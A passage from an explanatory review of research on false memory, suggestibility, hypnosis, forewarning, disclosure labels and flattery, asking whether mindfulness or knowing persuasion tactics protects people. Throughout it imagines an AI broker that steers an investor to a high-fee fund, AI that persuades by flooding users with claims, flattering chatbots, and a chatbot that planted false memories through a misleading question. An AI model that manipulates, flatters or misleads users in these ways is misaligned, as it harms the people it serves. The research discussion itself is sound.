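None of the differences in memory was statistically significant. In Sherman and Grange's analysis, the false-recall results were about 9.5 times more likely if the three groups were the same than if they differed. By a rough calculation from their standard errors, the difference between meditators and mind-wanderers was zero, give or take 6 points. That rules out a gap close to the 19 points on the "trash" list and makes the 8-point gap in Wilson's second experiment look unlikely. A larger difference is possible between the meditators and the join-the-dots group, with a range from about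 2 points fewer false memories among the meditators to about 10 points more.

The last row of the table shows why the control group matters. People filled in a questionnaire before and after the exercise about how mindful they felt. The recording that told people to let their minds wander raised their scores nearly as much as the meditation did. Meditators also reported more off-task thoughts than people doing puzzles, which is unsurprising because beginners' minds wander a lot when they try to meditate. An experiment that compares only these two recordings may therefore be comparing two very similar mental states.

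Mind-wandering might itself also change the rate of false memories. To think of "trash", a person has to take in enough of the list to get the theme. If her mind is elsewhere, she takes in fewer words, and most theories then predict fewer false memories. In that case, 39% could have been the ordinary rate for the "trash" list, and mind-wandering could have lowered the other group's rate to 20%. But Wilson's mind-wanderers remembered the real words about as well as the meditators did, and they should have remembered fewer if they weren't paying attention.

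Wilson's second experiment measured everyone's false recall before and after the recording, but Sherman and Grange found that the two sets of lists weren't equivalent. Some lists make people think of the critical item much more strongly than others, and this strength is one of the best predictors of false recall. It averaged 0.214 for the lists students saw before the recording and 0.115 for those they saw after it, so false recall should have fallen, all else being equal. The mind-wanderers' rate stayed level, which might mean that mind-wandering increased their false recall. Both groups saw the same lists, so the mismatch can't explain the gap between them, but mind-wandering may not have been a neutral baseline.

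The replication has weaknesses too. Its twelve lists, with three minutes of recall each, took about 40 minutes, and any effect of the 15-minute recording may not have lasted that long. Wilson's students saw the "trash" list straight after their recording. Sherman and Grange planned to check whether the effect faded by comparing early lists with late ones, but they forgot to record the order in which people saw them.

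They also looked at whether people who felt more mindful after the exercise, whichever group they were in, had more false memories. There was some sign that they did, in both recall and recognition. But this came from 20 unplanned analyses with no correction for multiple comparisons, and the p-values were mostly just under 0.05. The result justifies little more than running another study with a puzzle group and a single list straight after the recording.

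### Other attempts

Baranski and Was (2017), in *Mindfulness Meditation May Not Increase False-Memory*, had already failed twice to find the effect. In their first experiment they warned half of the participants that the lists would provoke false memories, and meditation made no difference with or without the warning. Their second experiment followed the before-and-after design and added a puzzle group. False recall fell in all three groups, and an exploratory analysis suggested that it fell most among the meditators. *The mindfulness question*, a Towson University thesis that closely followed Wilson's procedure, reports no measurable effect on true or false memories. Its participants' d′ rose from the first test to the second, whereas it fell among Wilson's 215 students.

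In all of these experiments, people meditated before they saw the words they were later tested on. Meditating just before the memory test may work differently. *Mindfulness and false memories* (Ayache, Abichou and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2016 study by Lloyd and others in which people who meditated for three minutes falsely recognised fewer items than people who listened to a story. This happened only when they meditated just before the test, not when they meditated before learning. In 2018, Calvillo and others also found less false recognition on the DRM task when people meditated after studying the lists.

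For the investor, this would be the difference between meditating before the broker calls and meditating before she tries to remember what the broker promised. Meditating before recall sounds more useful, and the source-monitoring account gives no reason to expect it to do harm, since any traces of her thinking would already be in memory. The evidence that it helps is still limited.

Bitton and colleagues tested whether the style of meditation explains the disagreements. They gave 34 beginners eight minutes of either focused attention or open monitoring, and tested their recall of three lists before and three after. False recall rose in both groups, from 20% to 49% overall, with no significant difference between the styles. The researchers had expected focused attention to reduce it and open monitoring to increase it.

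This is weaker support for Wilson than it looks, because most of the overall rise came from the half of participants who began with the lists for "doctor", "sleep" and "sweet". These 17 people had 51 chances to recall a critical item before meditating, and did so once. DRM lists usually produce a false memory about half the time, so this starting point is bizarrely low. The other 17 people went from 37% to 51%, which could easily be chance. The study also had no group that didn't meditate, as Bitton and colleagues acknowledge, so the rise may have come from people working out during the first round that each list had a theme. The study does little to settle whether meditation raises false memories, and it had too few people to detect a moderate difference between the meditation styles.

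### Accuracy and response bias

Some of the confusion comes from counting only false memories, because a rise or fall in them may reflect only response bias. Four more experiments measured correct memories as well as false ones. The psychologist Eyal Rosenstreich published two of them in 2016. The first compared 29 students who practised mindfulness for five weeks with 22 on a waiting list, and the second compared 21 students who did a single session with 19 who let their minds wander. *Using a False Memory Paradigm to Understand the Cognitive Effects of Meditation* (Wendt, Bell and colleagues, 2021) compared a guided body scan, breathing-focused meditation and mind-wandering, and tested recognition a day later. Ayache and colleagues replaced the word lists with objects on shop stalls in a virtual city. Their 44 participants, none of whom practised meditation, listened to either a 15-minute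 breathing exercise or a philosophical tale, and then walked round the stalls.

| | Correct recognition | False recognition | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, word pairs | Level | Higher | Less accurate |
| Rosenstreich | Higher | Higher | Readier to say "old", or better at picking up the theme |
| Wendt and colleagues, next day | Lower | Lower | More cautious |
| Ayache and colleagues | Level | Level | Slightly more accurate |

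Only Wilson's result looks like damage to memory. Rosenstreich's is harder to interpret. The increase was limited to the false memories that the lists were designed to provoke, whereas a greater readiness to say "old" after meditation should have produced more mistakes of every kind. Ayache and colleagues discuss another possible explanation, that meditation frees up attention. A student who attends closely to "garbage", "junk" and "rubbish" would remember more of those words but also get a stronger sense of "trash", so the false memories would be a by-product of learning the list well. People with Alzheimer's disease have been found to produce fewer of these false memories than healthy people, so producing many on the DRM task doesn't necessarily mean having a bad memory.

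Wendt and colleagues found no effect on recall straight after each list. The drop in both correct and false recognition the next day may reflect more cautious answering, one of the explanations they suggest. Ayache and colleagues similarly describe the 2018 result from Calvillo and others as a more conservative response bias. Some of the evidence that meditation reduces false memories may therefore be no stronger than the evidence that it increases them.

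The virtual city is closer to everyday life, and its results are mildly encouraging. False recall was 9% in both groups, response bias was almost identical, and the meditators scored slightly higher on a measure of discrimination similar to d′ (0.77 against 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing). But the meditators took 79 seconds longer over the walk, which gave them more time to look at things, although Ayache and colleagues adjusted for this statistically. Their test of the difference has 167 degrees of freedom, but the study had only 44 participants. The test therefore seems to have treated each person's four scores, one for each type of wrong item, as if they came from four different people, which makes a chance difference look more convincing than it is.

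Rosenstreich's first experiment is the only one of these with sustained training, but it involved 51 students over five weeks, so it provides little evidence about years of practice. Bitton and colleagues mention a study in which daily meditation improved correct memory after eight weeks but not after four. Longer training may well have benefits that an induction doesn't, but it is still unclear whether it changes false memories, and in which direction.

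### From word lists to persuasion

Even if Wilson was right that meditation makes people more likely to falsely remember "trash", this would matter for persuasion only if the people or practices that do badly on word lists also do badly when someone else supplies the false information. Psychologists call this second kind of error the misinformation effect, in which people witness an event, receive misleading information about it, and later remember the misleading details as part of the event. Chan's chatbot produced such errors by asking about a car that the robbers never had.

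In *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013) gave both tests to the same 120 students. The students watched two minutes of security footage of an armed robbery at a jeweller's and studied five DRM lists, which were presented as an unrelated filler task. They then read misleading details about the robbery in a statement by another "witness", or heard them in a discussion with someone secretly working for the researchers. Both tests produced many errors. On the DRM test, students falsely recognised 68% of the critical items but only 3% of unrelated new words.

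But the students who made many errors on one test were no more likely to make them on the other. Ost and colleagues calculated 30 correlations between different measures of the two kinds of error. The average was −0.01. The strongest was only −0.10, which means that students who made more errors of one kind tended to make slightly fewer of the other.

Neither test is very reliable, which could hide a real connection. Ost and colleagues estimated that this unreliability would shrink any true correlation to 50–60% of its size. With 120 people, a correlation of −0.01 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.17. After allowing for the shrinkage, a true correlation of up to about 0.3 remains possible, but not a strong one.

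In a later preregistered online study, *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks*, Devitt and Foster (2025) also found almost no correlation between DRM and misinformation errors (−0.01 in younger adults and −0.03 in older adults). They report that the earlier studies that found a significant link had an average correlation of 0.13. At that level, one score explains less than 2% of the variation in the other.

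Devitt and Foster also included a test in which people who have studied "snowman" and "sandcastle" may falsely recognise "sandman". Among younger adults, errors on this test correlated with DRM errors (0.39). The correlation fell to 0.06 after adjusting for how often each person mistook completely new words for studied ones, so it mostly reflected response bias.

*The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* reports an exception. When the suggested details were closely related in meaning to what people had seen, DRM errors and suggested false memories had correlations of 0.23 to 0.38, after controlling for age. This makes sense because a suggestion that fits the scene resembles a critical item that fits the list. The two kinds of error may therefore overlap in some of the cases that matter, such as a false suggestion that a robbery involved a getaway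 car.

Mostly, though, they seem to be different. Ost and colleagues suggest that DRM errors arise spontaneously from ordinary associations, while misinformation errors depend on an outside suggestion. Nobody tells the student that "trash" was on the list, so she has no source to judge and no social pressure to resist.

A zero correlation between people doesn't prove that meditation would affect only one of the two errors. A bad night's sleep, for example, might make everyone worse at two tests whose scores are uncorrelated. But a result for one error can't be assumed to hold for the other, so finding out how mindfulness affects people's response to suggestion requires tests that use suggestions. Such tests are still only indirect evidence about persuasion, which doesn't require any memory error. An investor could remember every word of a broker's pitch and still be persuaded to buy the wrong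 fund.

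## Mindfulness, suggestion and social influence

Researchers have studied how mindfulness affects responses to two kinds of suggestion from another person: misleading details about a crime or other event, and hypnotic suggestions.

These studies differ in how much they can show about cause and effect. People who score high on a mindfulness questionnaire may resist suggestion because they are mindful or because of something else about them. Comparing experienced meditators with other people has a similar problem, since anyone who has meditated for ten years chose to start and kept going. To show that mindfulness changes suggestibility, researchers have to assign some people to practise it, preferably at random, and give the others something equally convincing to do. Even then, a result from a three-minute mindfulness recording may not apply to years of practice.

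### Misleading information about an event

In *Minding the source*, Alberts, Otgaar and Kalagi (2017) had some people do a brief meditation and gave the others no exercise. Everyone then watched a video of a crime and received misinformation about it. The meditators were better at identifying where details had come from, but their memory was otherwise no better. This is encouraging, because witnesses need to separate what they saw from what they were told afterwards. It also conflicts with the usual explanation of the word-list results, which is that meditation makes source monitoring harder.

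However, people who have just meditated may have higher expectations of their performance than people who have done nothing. An undergraduate thesis by Price (2017), *Does Mindful Meditation Enhance Eyewitness Memory and Prevent the Misinformation Effect?*, tested the effect of such expectations. 160 students spent three minutes on either a breathing meditation or a Sudoku puzzle, and Price told half of each group that their task would help their memory. The students watched a 22-minute burglary scene from the film *Rififi* and then heard a narrator describe it with eight details changed, such as a necklace in place of a ring. The table shows how many of the false details they later reported as part of the film.

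| | Told that the task helps memory | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Meditation | 32% | 37% |
| Sudoku | 35% | 42% |

Telling students that their task would help them reduced these errors by about 6 points, even when the task was a Sudoku. Meditating reduced the errors by about 4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, the true effect of meditating could be anything from a 10-point reduction to a slight increase, so the thesis doesn't show that meditation is useless. Since it found that expectation alone can reduce these errors, the meditators in the study by Alberts and colleagues might have done better simply because they expected to.

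Price also asked students whether they remembered contradictions between the film and the narration. The meditators remembered 38% of them and the Sudoku group 45%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Among the meditators, those who felt more mindful reported fewer false details but also remembered fewer contradictions. Price's explanation is that someone who listens without judging gives less weight to each sentence, and so takes in less of the narration.

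If that's right, these students resisted the misinformation much as someone who wasn't listening would. An investor who listened to her broker this way would pick up fewer of his false claims, but she would also miss true ones and be less likely to notice when he contradicted himself. The findings are only correlations within one group of 80 people, so this explanation is a guess.

The best evidence on longer practice comes from teenagers. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Mindfulness on Young Adolescents' Eyewitness Memory and Suggestibility*, randomly assigned students aged 13 and 14 to an eight-week programme of either mindfulness or social and emotional learning. After the seventh week, the students took part in an event. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer questioned them about it and introduced misleading information. A week later, the mindfulness group reported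 more false information than the other group.

This study's advantages over the other two are its weeks of practice, a comparison group with its own programme, and a misleading interviewer. But it had only 48 participants, and the mindfulness group's extra errors were "non-specific", according to a review by Metres and Nyhus (2025), *Impacts of Mindfulness Meditation on Episodic Memory*. Those errors may have been general mistakes rather than details that the interviewer had suggested. Lessons in social and emotional skills might also have made the comparison group better at disagreeing with an adult, which could make mindfulness look harmful even if it wasn't.

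Metres and Nyhus also describe a more positive result from a 2019 study that Nyhus worked on, in which people who had taken a four-week mindfulness course were better at distinguishing the sources of their memories than people on a waiting list. The 40 participants weren't given misinformation, so the study measured a skill that might help people resist suggestion, not resistance itself. As in Alberts's study, the comparison group had no reason to expect an improvement.

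The timing of the meditation may matter here, as it seemed to with word lists. Calvillo, Flores and Gonzales (2017) found a benefit only when people meditated after studying the lists (*A Mindfulness Induction after Encoding Decreases False Recognition of Critical Lures*). Both Alberts and Price had people meditate before the video, so their results don't show whether meditating between hearing the misinformation and being questioned would help.

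### Hypnotic suggestion

To measure how hypnotisable someone is, a researcher reads out a series of suggestions, such as that a mosquito is buzzing nearby, and counts how many the person responds to. A successful response feels involuntary or real, as when the person's arm seems to rise by itself or they seem to hear the mosquito.

Dienes, Lush and colleagues, in *Hypnosis as self-deception; Meditation as self-insight*, explain this with cold control theory, which distinguishes between an intention, such as the intention to lift an arm, and a person's awareness of having it. In their view, a hypnotised person intends to lift her arm and does so in the ordinary way. The response is hypnotic because she falsely believes that she isn't doing it on purpose. According to the theory, she deceives herself in order to have the experience that the hypnotist has described.

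Other psychologists disagree. Some think that expecting the arm to rise is enough to make it rise, without any intention. Others think that hypnosis weakens the brain's control over action, so the movement really is closer to automatic. Lush and Dienes (2019) object to the weakened-control view in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, arguing that a lot of evidence shows people using deliberate control when they respond to hypnosis.

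If cold control theory is right, mindfulness should make people harder to hypnotise. Meditators practise noticing their thoughts, feelings and intentions as they arise, and someone who notices an intention to lift her arm will find it hard to believe that the arm is rising by itself.

Questionnaires give this idea only weak support. On a scale from 1 to 6, highly hypnotisable people rated their everyday mindfulness at 3.28 on average, and people who were hard to hypnotise rated theirs at 3.52. Another team found almost no correlation (0.03) between hypnotisability and a different mindfulness questionnaire among 77 people, but found a modest negative one (−0.29) with a test of attention to breathing. It is also awkward to ask people how aware they are of their own minds when, according to the theory, some of them are bad at knowing this.

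The differences are larger among experienced meditators. Dienes and colleagues report one comparison in which 12 expert meditators responded to an average of 3 out of 12 suggestions, while more than 500 other people averaged 5.5. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes toward hypnosis and whether they expected it to work.

In another study, the researchers rewrote the hypnosis script to make it sound like a Buddhist exercise. They tested 14 people who had meditated for at least five years and 14 who hadn't, giving half of each group the new script and half the usual one. Everyone rated how strongly they felt each suggested experience, from 0 to 5. The meditators averaged 0.1 with the usual script and 0.5 with the Buddhist one, while the others averaged 1.9 and 2.0. The meditators had lower expectations even with the Buddhist script, so expectations may explain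 part of the gap. But Terhune and Hedman (2017) summarise the research as showing that meditators' suggestibility is reduced or average.

### When people notice their intentions

Lush, Naish and Dienes tested the proposed mechanism in a study published in 2016. They asked people to lift a finger whenever they liked while watching a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards, people reported where the hand had been when they first noticed their intention to move. The apparatus recorded when the finger actually moved. Dienes and colleagues gave these figures before the study was published:

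| | People | Average reported time of the intention |
|---|---|---|
| Highly hypnotisable | 7 | 119 ms after the movement |
| Medium | 21 | 5 ms after |
| Hard to hypnotise | 21 | 25 ms before |
| Experienced meditators | 15 | 66 ms before |

The meditators had practised for an average of ten years. Their answers were also much more consistent than those of people who were hard to hypnotise, although the two groups' average times didn't differ by a statistically significant amount. These results fit the theory, since people who notice their intentions late should more easily miss them altogether.

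But an earlier answer isn't necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows exactly when each intention began. Dienes and colleagues also acknowledge that the meditators might have learned a Buddhist theory that intentions come before actions and reported what it predicted. Lush and Dienes discuss another possibility, that differences on this task reflect how readily people act on certain slow changes in brain activity. If so, the groups might differ in when they move rather than in how well they know their own intentions.

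Better awareness of intentions can even go along with less accurate perception. Lush, Parkinson and Dienes (2016), in *Illusory Temporal Binding in Meditators*, studied an illusion in which the result of a deliberate action seems to happen sooner than it does. For example, if someone presses a button that sounds a tone a moment later, the tone seems closer to the press. Experienced meditators showed a larger shift than non-meditators. An error of a few milliseconds has little practical effect, but it shows that being more aware of one's own mind doesn't make all of one's judgements more accurate.

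### Does mindfulness cause the difference?

Some experiments have instead disrupted people's awareness of their own minds. Dienes and a colleague used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the left prefrontal cortex, a region that may help people monitor their mental states. Hypnotic responses rose by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 5. In another experiment, people who drank alcohol responded 0.8 points more strongly than people who drank a placebo. Not every way of impairing the brain seems to increase hypnotic responses, since a tiring self-control task lowered them by about half a point.

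These results are better evidence of causation than the comparisons with meditators, but alcohol and magnetic pulses have many effects besides reducing self-awareness. Even if losing self-awareness makes people more suggestible, raising it above its usual level might not make them less suggestible.

Dienes and colleagues therefore call randomly assigning people to mindfulness training the "acid test". They planned to compare training in awareness of one's mental states with training in awareness of the physical world, and predicted that only the first would substantially reduce hypnotic response. The result was inconclusive. *Effects of a short term mindfulness intervention on hypnotisability and mental health* reports that the difference in hypnotic response could have been due to chance, and that detecting the expected effect would take about 3,000 participants. An effect that small probably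 wouldn't protect any one person very much, although years of practice might do more than a short course.

*Direct comparisons between hypnosis and meditation*, a short review, describes an older study by Heide and others in which brief meditation training didn't change hypnotic response either. The review also suggests that meditation might make a person easier to hypnotise by training concentration, but harder to hypnotise by training self-awareness. Earlier researchers had found that good concentration was necessary, though not sufficient, for being hypnotisable, and that hypnotisable people had fewer distracting thoughts.

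Responding to hypnosis is very different from buying a fund. A hypnotized person may feel that her hand is moving by itself, but the investor who picks the high-fee fund knows that she is choosing it. She doesn't know that her broker has steered her, and noticing a few hundredths of a second sooner that she intends to sign wouldn't help her discover that.

### Attitudes and choices

None of these studies tested how meditators respond to an AI, or to anyone trying to change their opinions or sell them something, so any argument for or against mindfulness as protection has to rely partly on how it is supposed to work.

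Supporters of mindfulness can point out that having an impulse is different from acting on it. Someone who sees "I have to buy this today" as a passing thought can more easily ask whether it's true. Dienes and colleagues describe a similar practice among the Stoics, who tried to assess an impression calmly before accepting it. Being less emotionally reactive might also help. The trial that was inconclusive about hypnosis found that training in awareness of mental states reduced anxiety and depression by 0.3 points on the rating scale. If a broker relies on fear of missing out, an investor who is less anxious and used to waiting for feelings to pass should be harder to rush.

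This would help much less against an AI that persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. The investor may feel no urge to resist, because she notices only that the case for the fund seems to be getting stronger. Calmly watching herself become convinced doesn't tell her whether the figures are right. A pause would still help if she used it to check them, but she doesn't need to learn to meditate to make a rule of waiting a day before investing.

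Mindfulness might even make this kind of AI more persuasive. Metres and Nyhus conclude from 26 papers that mindfulness moderately improves correct recall and recognition. If people change their minds because of the information they receive, someone who pays closer attention and remembers more of it could be persuaded more, by false claims as well as true ones. She would also have more to compare and check later, so better attention could make her either easier or harder to persuade.

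The more common worry is that mindfulness teaches people to suspend judgement. A person who has practised letting thoughts go by might stop trying to evaluate claims when a conversation contains dozens of them. She could then accept more claims or, as Price suggested, take in fewer, but neither would make her better at telling good advice from bad.

This worry is strongest for beginners following a simple recording. Dienes and colleagues discuss early Buddhist texts that compare mindfulness to a gatekeeper who lets in only wholesome mental reactions, which involves plenty of judgement. But the gatekeeper judges reactions, and the investor also needs to judge claims about fees.

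There is some evidence that mindfulness makes people less suspicious. In a doctoral thesis, Mysko analysed a randomised trial in which 447 people in the UK and Hong Kong spent ten minutes a day for two weeks either practising mindfulness meditation or listening to classical music. Paranoia fell slightly more in the mindfulness group, with the difference accounting for about 1% of the variation in scores. Unfounded suspicion is unpleasant and can make people reject honest advice, so reducing it is usually good. But if mindfulness also made people more willing to trust advisers in general, it would help an investor whose broker was honest and harm one whose broker wasn't. The trial measured paranoia, not responses to persuasion, so it can't show whether mindfulness has either effect.

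Expectations can affect both what people experience and how well they perform. *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* reports that suggestions can change people's experience even when they are only implied and nobody mentions hypnosis. A course that promises a calmer, clearer mind may therefore make some people feel harder to influence, whether or not they are. In Price's experiment, believing in the task improved performance, perhaps because students tried harder on the memory test. An investor who believes that meditation has made her hard to fool might also try harder, or she might stop checking the figures.

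To test whether mindfulness training protects people against persuasive AI, a trial could randomly assign investors to that training or to another course they found equally credible, then record which funds they bought after talking to an AI broker. Asking them how resistant they felt would mostly measure how much they believed in the course.

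## Knowing the tactics and being forewarned

Mindfulness trains people to watch their own minds, while persuasion knowledge is mostly about the other party, including what they want and how they are trying to get it. Persuasion knowledge is also quicker to teach, since a list of tactics fits on a page and a warning takes one sentence.

### The persuasion knowledge model

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders. In their model, a listener draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the subject, such as how fund fees work. Agent knowledge is about the particular persuader, such as how the broker earns his money. Persuasion knowledge is about persuasion in general, including how tactics affect the mind and whether they are effective and fair.

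Suppose the broker says that an offer closes at five o'clock. An investor who has never come across false deadlines takes this as a fact about the offer. Once she suspects a tactic, she takes it as a sign that the broker may not want her to have time to check. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. Earlier parts of the call can change meaning too, so she may now wonder about his friendliness.

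She may recognise a tactic and choose not to resist it. She might decide that the deadline is real, or enjoy the broker's compliments and buy the fund for other reasons. The model describes how people pursue their own goals when someone tries to persuade them, and those goals don't always require resistance. Persuasion knowledge will protect her only if she notices the attempt, has enough mental capacity to respond, and wants to resist.

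Recognizing a tactic takes spare attention, which is easy to overlook because people usually learn about tactics when they have time to think. The course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* cite a 2000 paper by Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani, who found that people's suspicions depend on how readily a sales motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. In their experiments, people who played the customer were less suspicious of a flattering salesperson than people who only observed, unless the motive was obvious. The customer had to keep up a conversation, and someone chatting with an AI that makes dozens of factual claims in 15 minutes has even more to follow.

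### Labelling an advertisement

Much online advertising looks like ordinary content, and regulators often require a label such as "sponsored", which tells people that it is advertising so they don't have to notice for themselves. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 61 papers that compared people who saw a disclosure with people who didn't. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size, a small correlation is about half of the corresponding Cohen's d, so a correlation of 0.11 corresponds to a d of roughly 0.22.

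| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | 0.26 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or critical thinking | 0.11 |
| Finding the source or message credible | −0.13 |
| Liking the brand | −0.11 |
| Intending to buy or otherwise act | −0.02 (not significant) |

Labels have less effect on outcomes that are closer to a purchase. They help people recognise an advertisement and make people like the brand slightly less, but there is no sign that they change what people intend to do. The last row draws on samples totalling about 138,000 people, so this isn't for lack of data.

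Eisend and colleagues also separated recognising an advertisement from understanding its purpose. People who recognised the advertisement tended to remember the brand better, but recognition had almost no overall relationship with liking the brand (−0.02). Understanding the persuasive purpose had a clear negative relationship with liking it (−0.33). The analysis uses correlations between people's answers, so it can't establish that understanding caused people to like the brand less. But it fits the idea that a label has to change what the message means to people, and that the word "advertisement" alone may not do this.

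The correlation between disclosure and liking the brand was −0.35 when the disclosure came after the content, and −0.05 otherwise. People who enjoy an article and then learn that a company paid for it may feel deceived, whereas people told at the start have nothing to reinterpret. However, this comparison is between different studies, which could have differed in other ways.

Labels are only one way to prompt persuasion knowledge, and *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2021) reviews the wider research. Most results show that persuasion knowledge makes people do more to cope with marketing and judge marketers' actions less favourably, but the findings vary considerably. Less favourable judgements aren't necessarily better ones. If a label lowers people's opinion of good and bad products equally, it has shifted their response bias without improving their discernment.

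### Warning people before a message

A forewarning can name the speaker's purpose, the position they will argue for, or both. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, combined the results of experiments on forewarning from the early 1960s onward. In the table, a positive d means warned people were closer to the speaker's position than the comparison group was, and a negative d means they were further from it.

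| Situation | Experiments | d |
|---|---|---|
| Warned, but message not yet delivered | 20 | 0.37 |
| Warned and given the message, compared with people given only the message | 17 | −0.38 |
| The same, when the topic would affect people soon | 6 | −0.92 |
| The same, when it wouldn't | 6 | −0.01 |
| The same, with an unrelated task between warning and message | 3 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Warned and given the message, compared with people given neither | 7 | 0.21 |

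The first row is odd because people who expected a persuasive message moved towards its position before hearing it. Wood and Quinn think they were protecting their self-image. Someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by deciding that she partly agreed all along. The shift was largest when the warning made people likely to expect that they would be persuaded. It was 0.71 when the speaker was an expert and about zero for a peer, and it reached 0.88 when people heard that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive. When the researchers cancelled the message, the shift almost disappeared.

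This is a problem for anyone who wants to warn the public that AI is more persuasive than any human, because that warning closely resembles the ones that produced the most agreement before people received the message. But the agreement probably wouldn't last, because once people had received the message, it made no detectable difference whether the warning had described the speaker as an expert or the message as highly persuasive.

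After receiving the message, people who had been warned did show resistance. An earlier meta-analysis by William Benoit (1998) found an effect of almost the same size, with an average correlation of 0.18 across 12 studies. The warning didn't need to be detailed. People resisted about as much when they knew only that someone would try to persuade them (−0.45) as when they knew only the topic and the position (−0.42).

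A warning probably prevented a little under two-thirds of the persuasion. Warned people still ended up 0.21 closer to the persuader than people who had heard nothing. Adding the 0.38 that the warning took away suggests that unwarned people would have moved by about 0.6. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from partly different experiments. The 0.21 is also uncertain. When Wood and Quinn allowed for real differences between studies, its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.61.

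The results for topics that would soon affect people are the most encouraging for the investor, because she is deciding what to do with her own money. In several of these experiments, students heard about an unpopular university policy, such as a new comprehensive exam, that would start either immediately or years later. Warned students resisted strongly when the policy would affect them. But two experiments by the same team, with only 10 and 20 students in each group, had very large effects of −2.31 and −2.70. By a rough calculation, the other four average about −0.6, which is still larger than the effect of warnings in general.

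When a short, unrelated task distracted people between the warning and the message, warned people were no more resistant than unwarned ones. Without the distraction, they seem to have used the gap to rehearse their own opinions and prepare objections. Three experiments in which people wrote down their thoughts after the warning are consistent with this (d = −0.64).

People who prepare objections after a warning don't necessarily judge arguments better. Wood and Quinn tested whether a warning's effect depended on the strength or number of the arguments, and found no significant difference for either. They had few experiments to compare, so they could have missed one. But if warnings sharpened judgement, they should have increased resistance to weak arguments more than to strong ones. The evidence so far fits at least as well with warnings making people more resistant to arguments in general,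 whatever their quality.

People in these experiments also had a position to defend, because every message attacked something they already believed. The investor has no opinion yet on which of three funds is best, so she has no objections to prepare. The warnings also came no more than 15 minutes before the message, whereas a course might come months before the broker's call.

### Learning to reject fake authorities

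Teaching people about a specific tactic should improve their judgement more than a general warning, because it gives them a test to apply. Sagarin, Cialdini, Rice and Serna (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught students to evaluate authority figures in advertisements. An advertisement passed if it used a real authority, rather than a model dressed as one, and that authority had expertise relevant to the product. A doctor recommending a medicine might pass, but an actor in a white coat wouldn't. The students practised on example advertisements, while a comparison group studied a different aspect of advertising.

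In the first experiment, the training made advertisements with fake authorities less persuasive and those with genuine ones more persuasive, so it improved discernment rather than raising general suspicion. In the second experiment, the effect extended to advertisements the students hadn't seen in training and was still there days later, outside the laboratory.

The third experiment tested whether students needed to believe that the lesson applied to them. The researchers told some students only that people like them were vulnerable to fake authorities. Others first rated an advertisement that used a fake authority. The researchers then told them that if they had found it even somewhat convincing, they had been fooled, and showed them what they had missed. The students who had seen their own mistake resisted fake authorities most. The training helped much less for those who had only been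 told they were vulnerable, even though they had learned the same rule.

The study is some of the best evidence that knowing a tactic can protect people, but the protection was narrow. The students learned one rule about one tactic, the appeal to authority, and the study measured how they rated advertisements, which can't adapt to a reader's objections. An AI broker may instead argue from fees and past returns.

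For the investor, the equivalent of the third experiment would be a practice broker who talks her into a poor fund and then reveals his commission. This exercise comes close to inoculation and might teach her more than a lecture on commissions would. But she may learn to trust nobody if the course never includes an honest broker.

### Why people think the lesson is for somebody else

Sagarin and colleagues call the obstacle an illusion of invulnerability. People accept that advertising works, but they don't think it works on them. A student who hears that fake experts fool people may agree and still see no reason to change how she reads advertisements.

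The sociologist W. Phillips Davison had described a related pattern in 1983, in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*. People tend to expect a message to influence others more than it influences them. Davison had been puzzled by a story from the Second World War, in which Japanese planes dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima urging Black American soldiers to surrender or desert, and the soldiers' unit was withdrawn the next day. He found no evidence that the leaflets had affected the soldiers, but they seemed to have affected the white officers, who worried about their effect on the soldiers.

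Some people are right to think they are harder to persuade than others, but many must be wrong, because the average person can't be harder to persuade than average. The mistake is hard to correct from experience, because people remember resisting the attempts that failed, but after being persuaded they usually remember having had good reasons.

A course in persuasion tactics could even make this worse. Someone who can name a dozen tactics has a new reason to think she would notice one, so if she notices none in a conversation, she may conclude that nobody is trying to influence her. This effect is plausible but not established.

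### Flattery that people see through

Someone who spots a tactic and dismisses it may still be influenced by it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this with flattery in a 2010 paper, *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*. In one study, 55 students read a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store, according to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they did the work. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that the advertisement praised its readers' sense of style, and that people overwhelmingly recognised it was flattering them to sell clothes.

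The researchers measured people's instant reactions to the store (the implicit attitude) and their considered answers about it (the explicit attitude). People had corrected for the flattery in their considered answers, but their instant reactions remained more favourable and were better at predicting how likely they said they were to shop at the store or join its club. The abstract in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* describes the two attitudes as coexisting, so the correction doesn't erase the first reaction.

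The gap between the two measures may not be due to flattery, since people might give kinder instant answers about any new shop. A further experiment makes flattery a more convincing explanation. Some people first wrote about something they would like to change in their personality, and others wrote about a trait they valued. Flattery then had a stronger effect on the instant reactions of the first group and a weaker effect on those of the second, as expected if people respond to compliments because they want to feel good about themselves.

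Still, the store was fictional, so the study couldn't test whether people would shop there, and psychologists have become more doubtful since 2010 about how well implicit measures predict behaviour. The safest conclusion is that a compliment may still affect someone who sees through it. This matters for chatbots, which often praise their users. An investor might roll her eyes each time the AI broker calls her question insightful, and still end up liking the broker more than it deserves.

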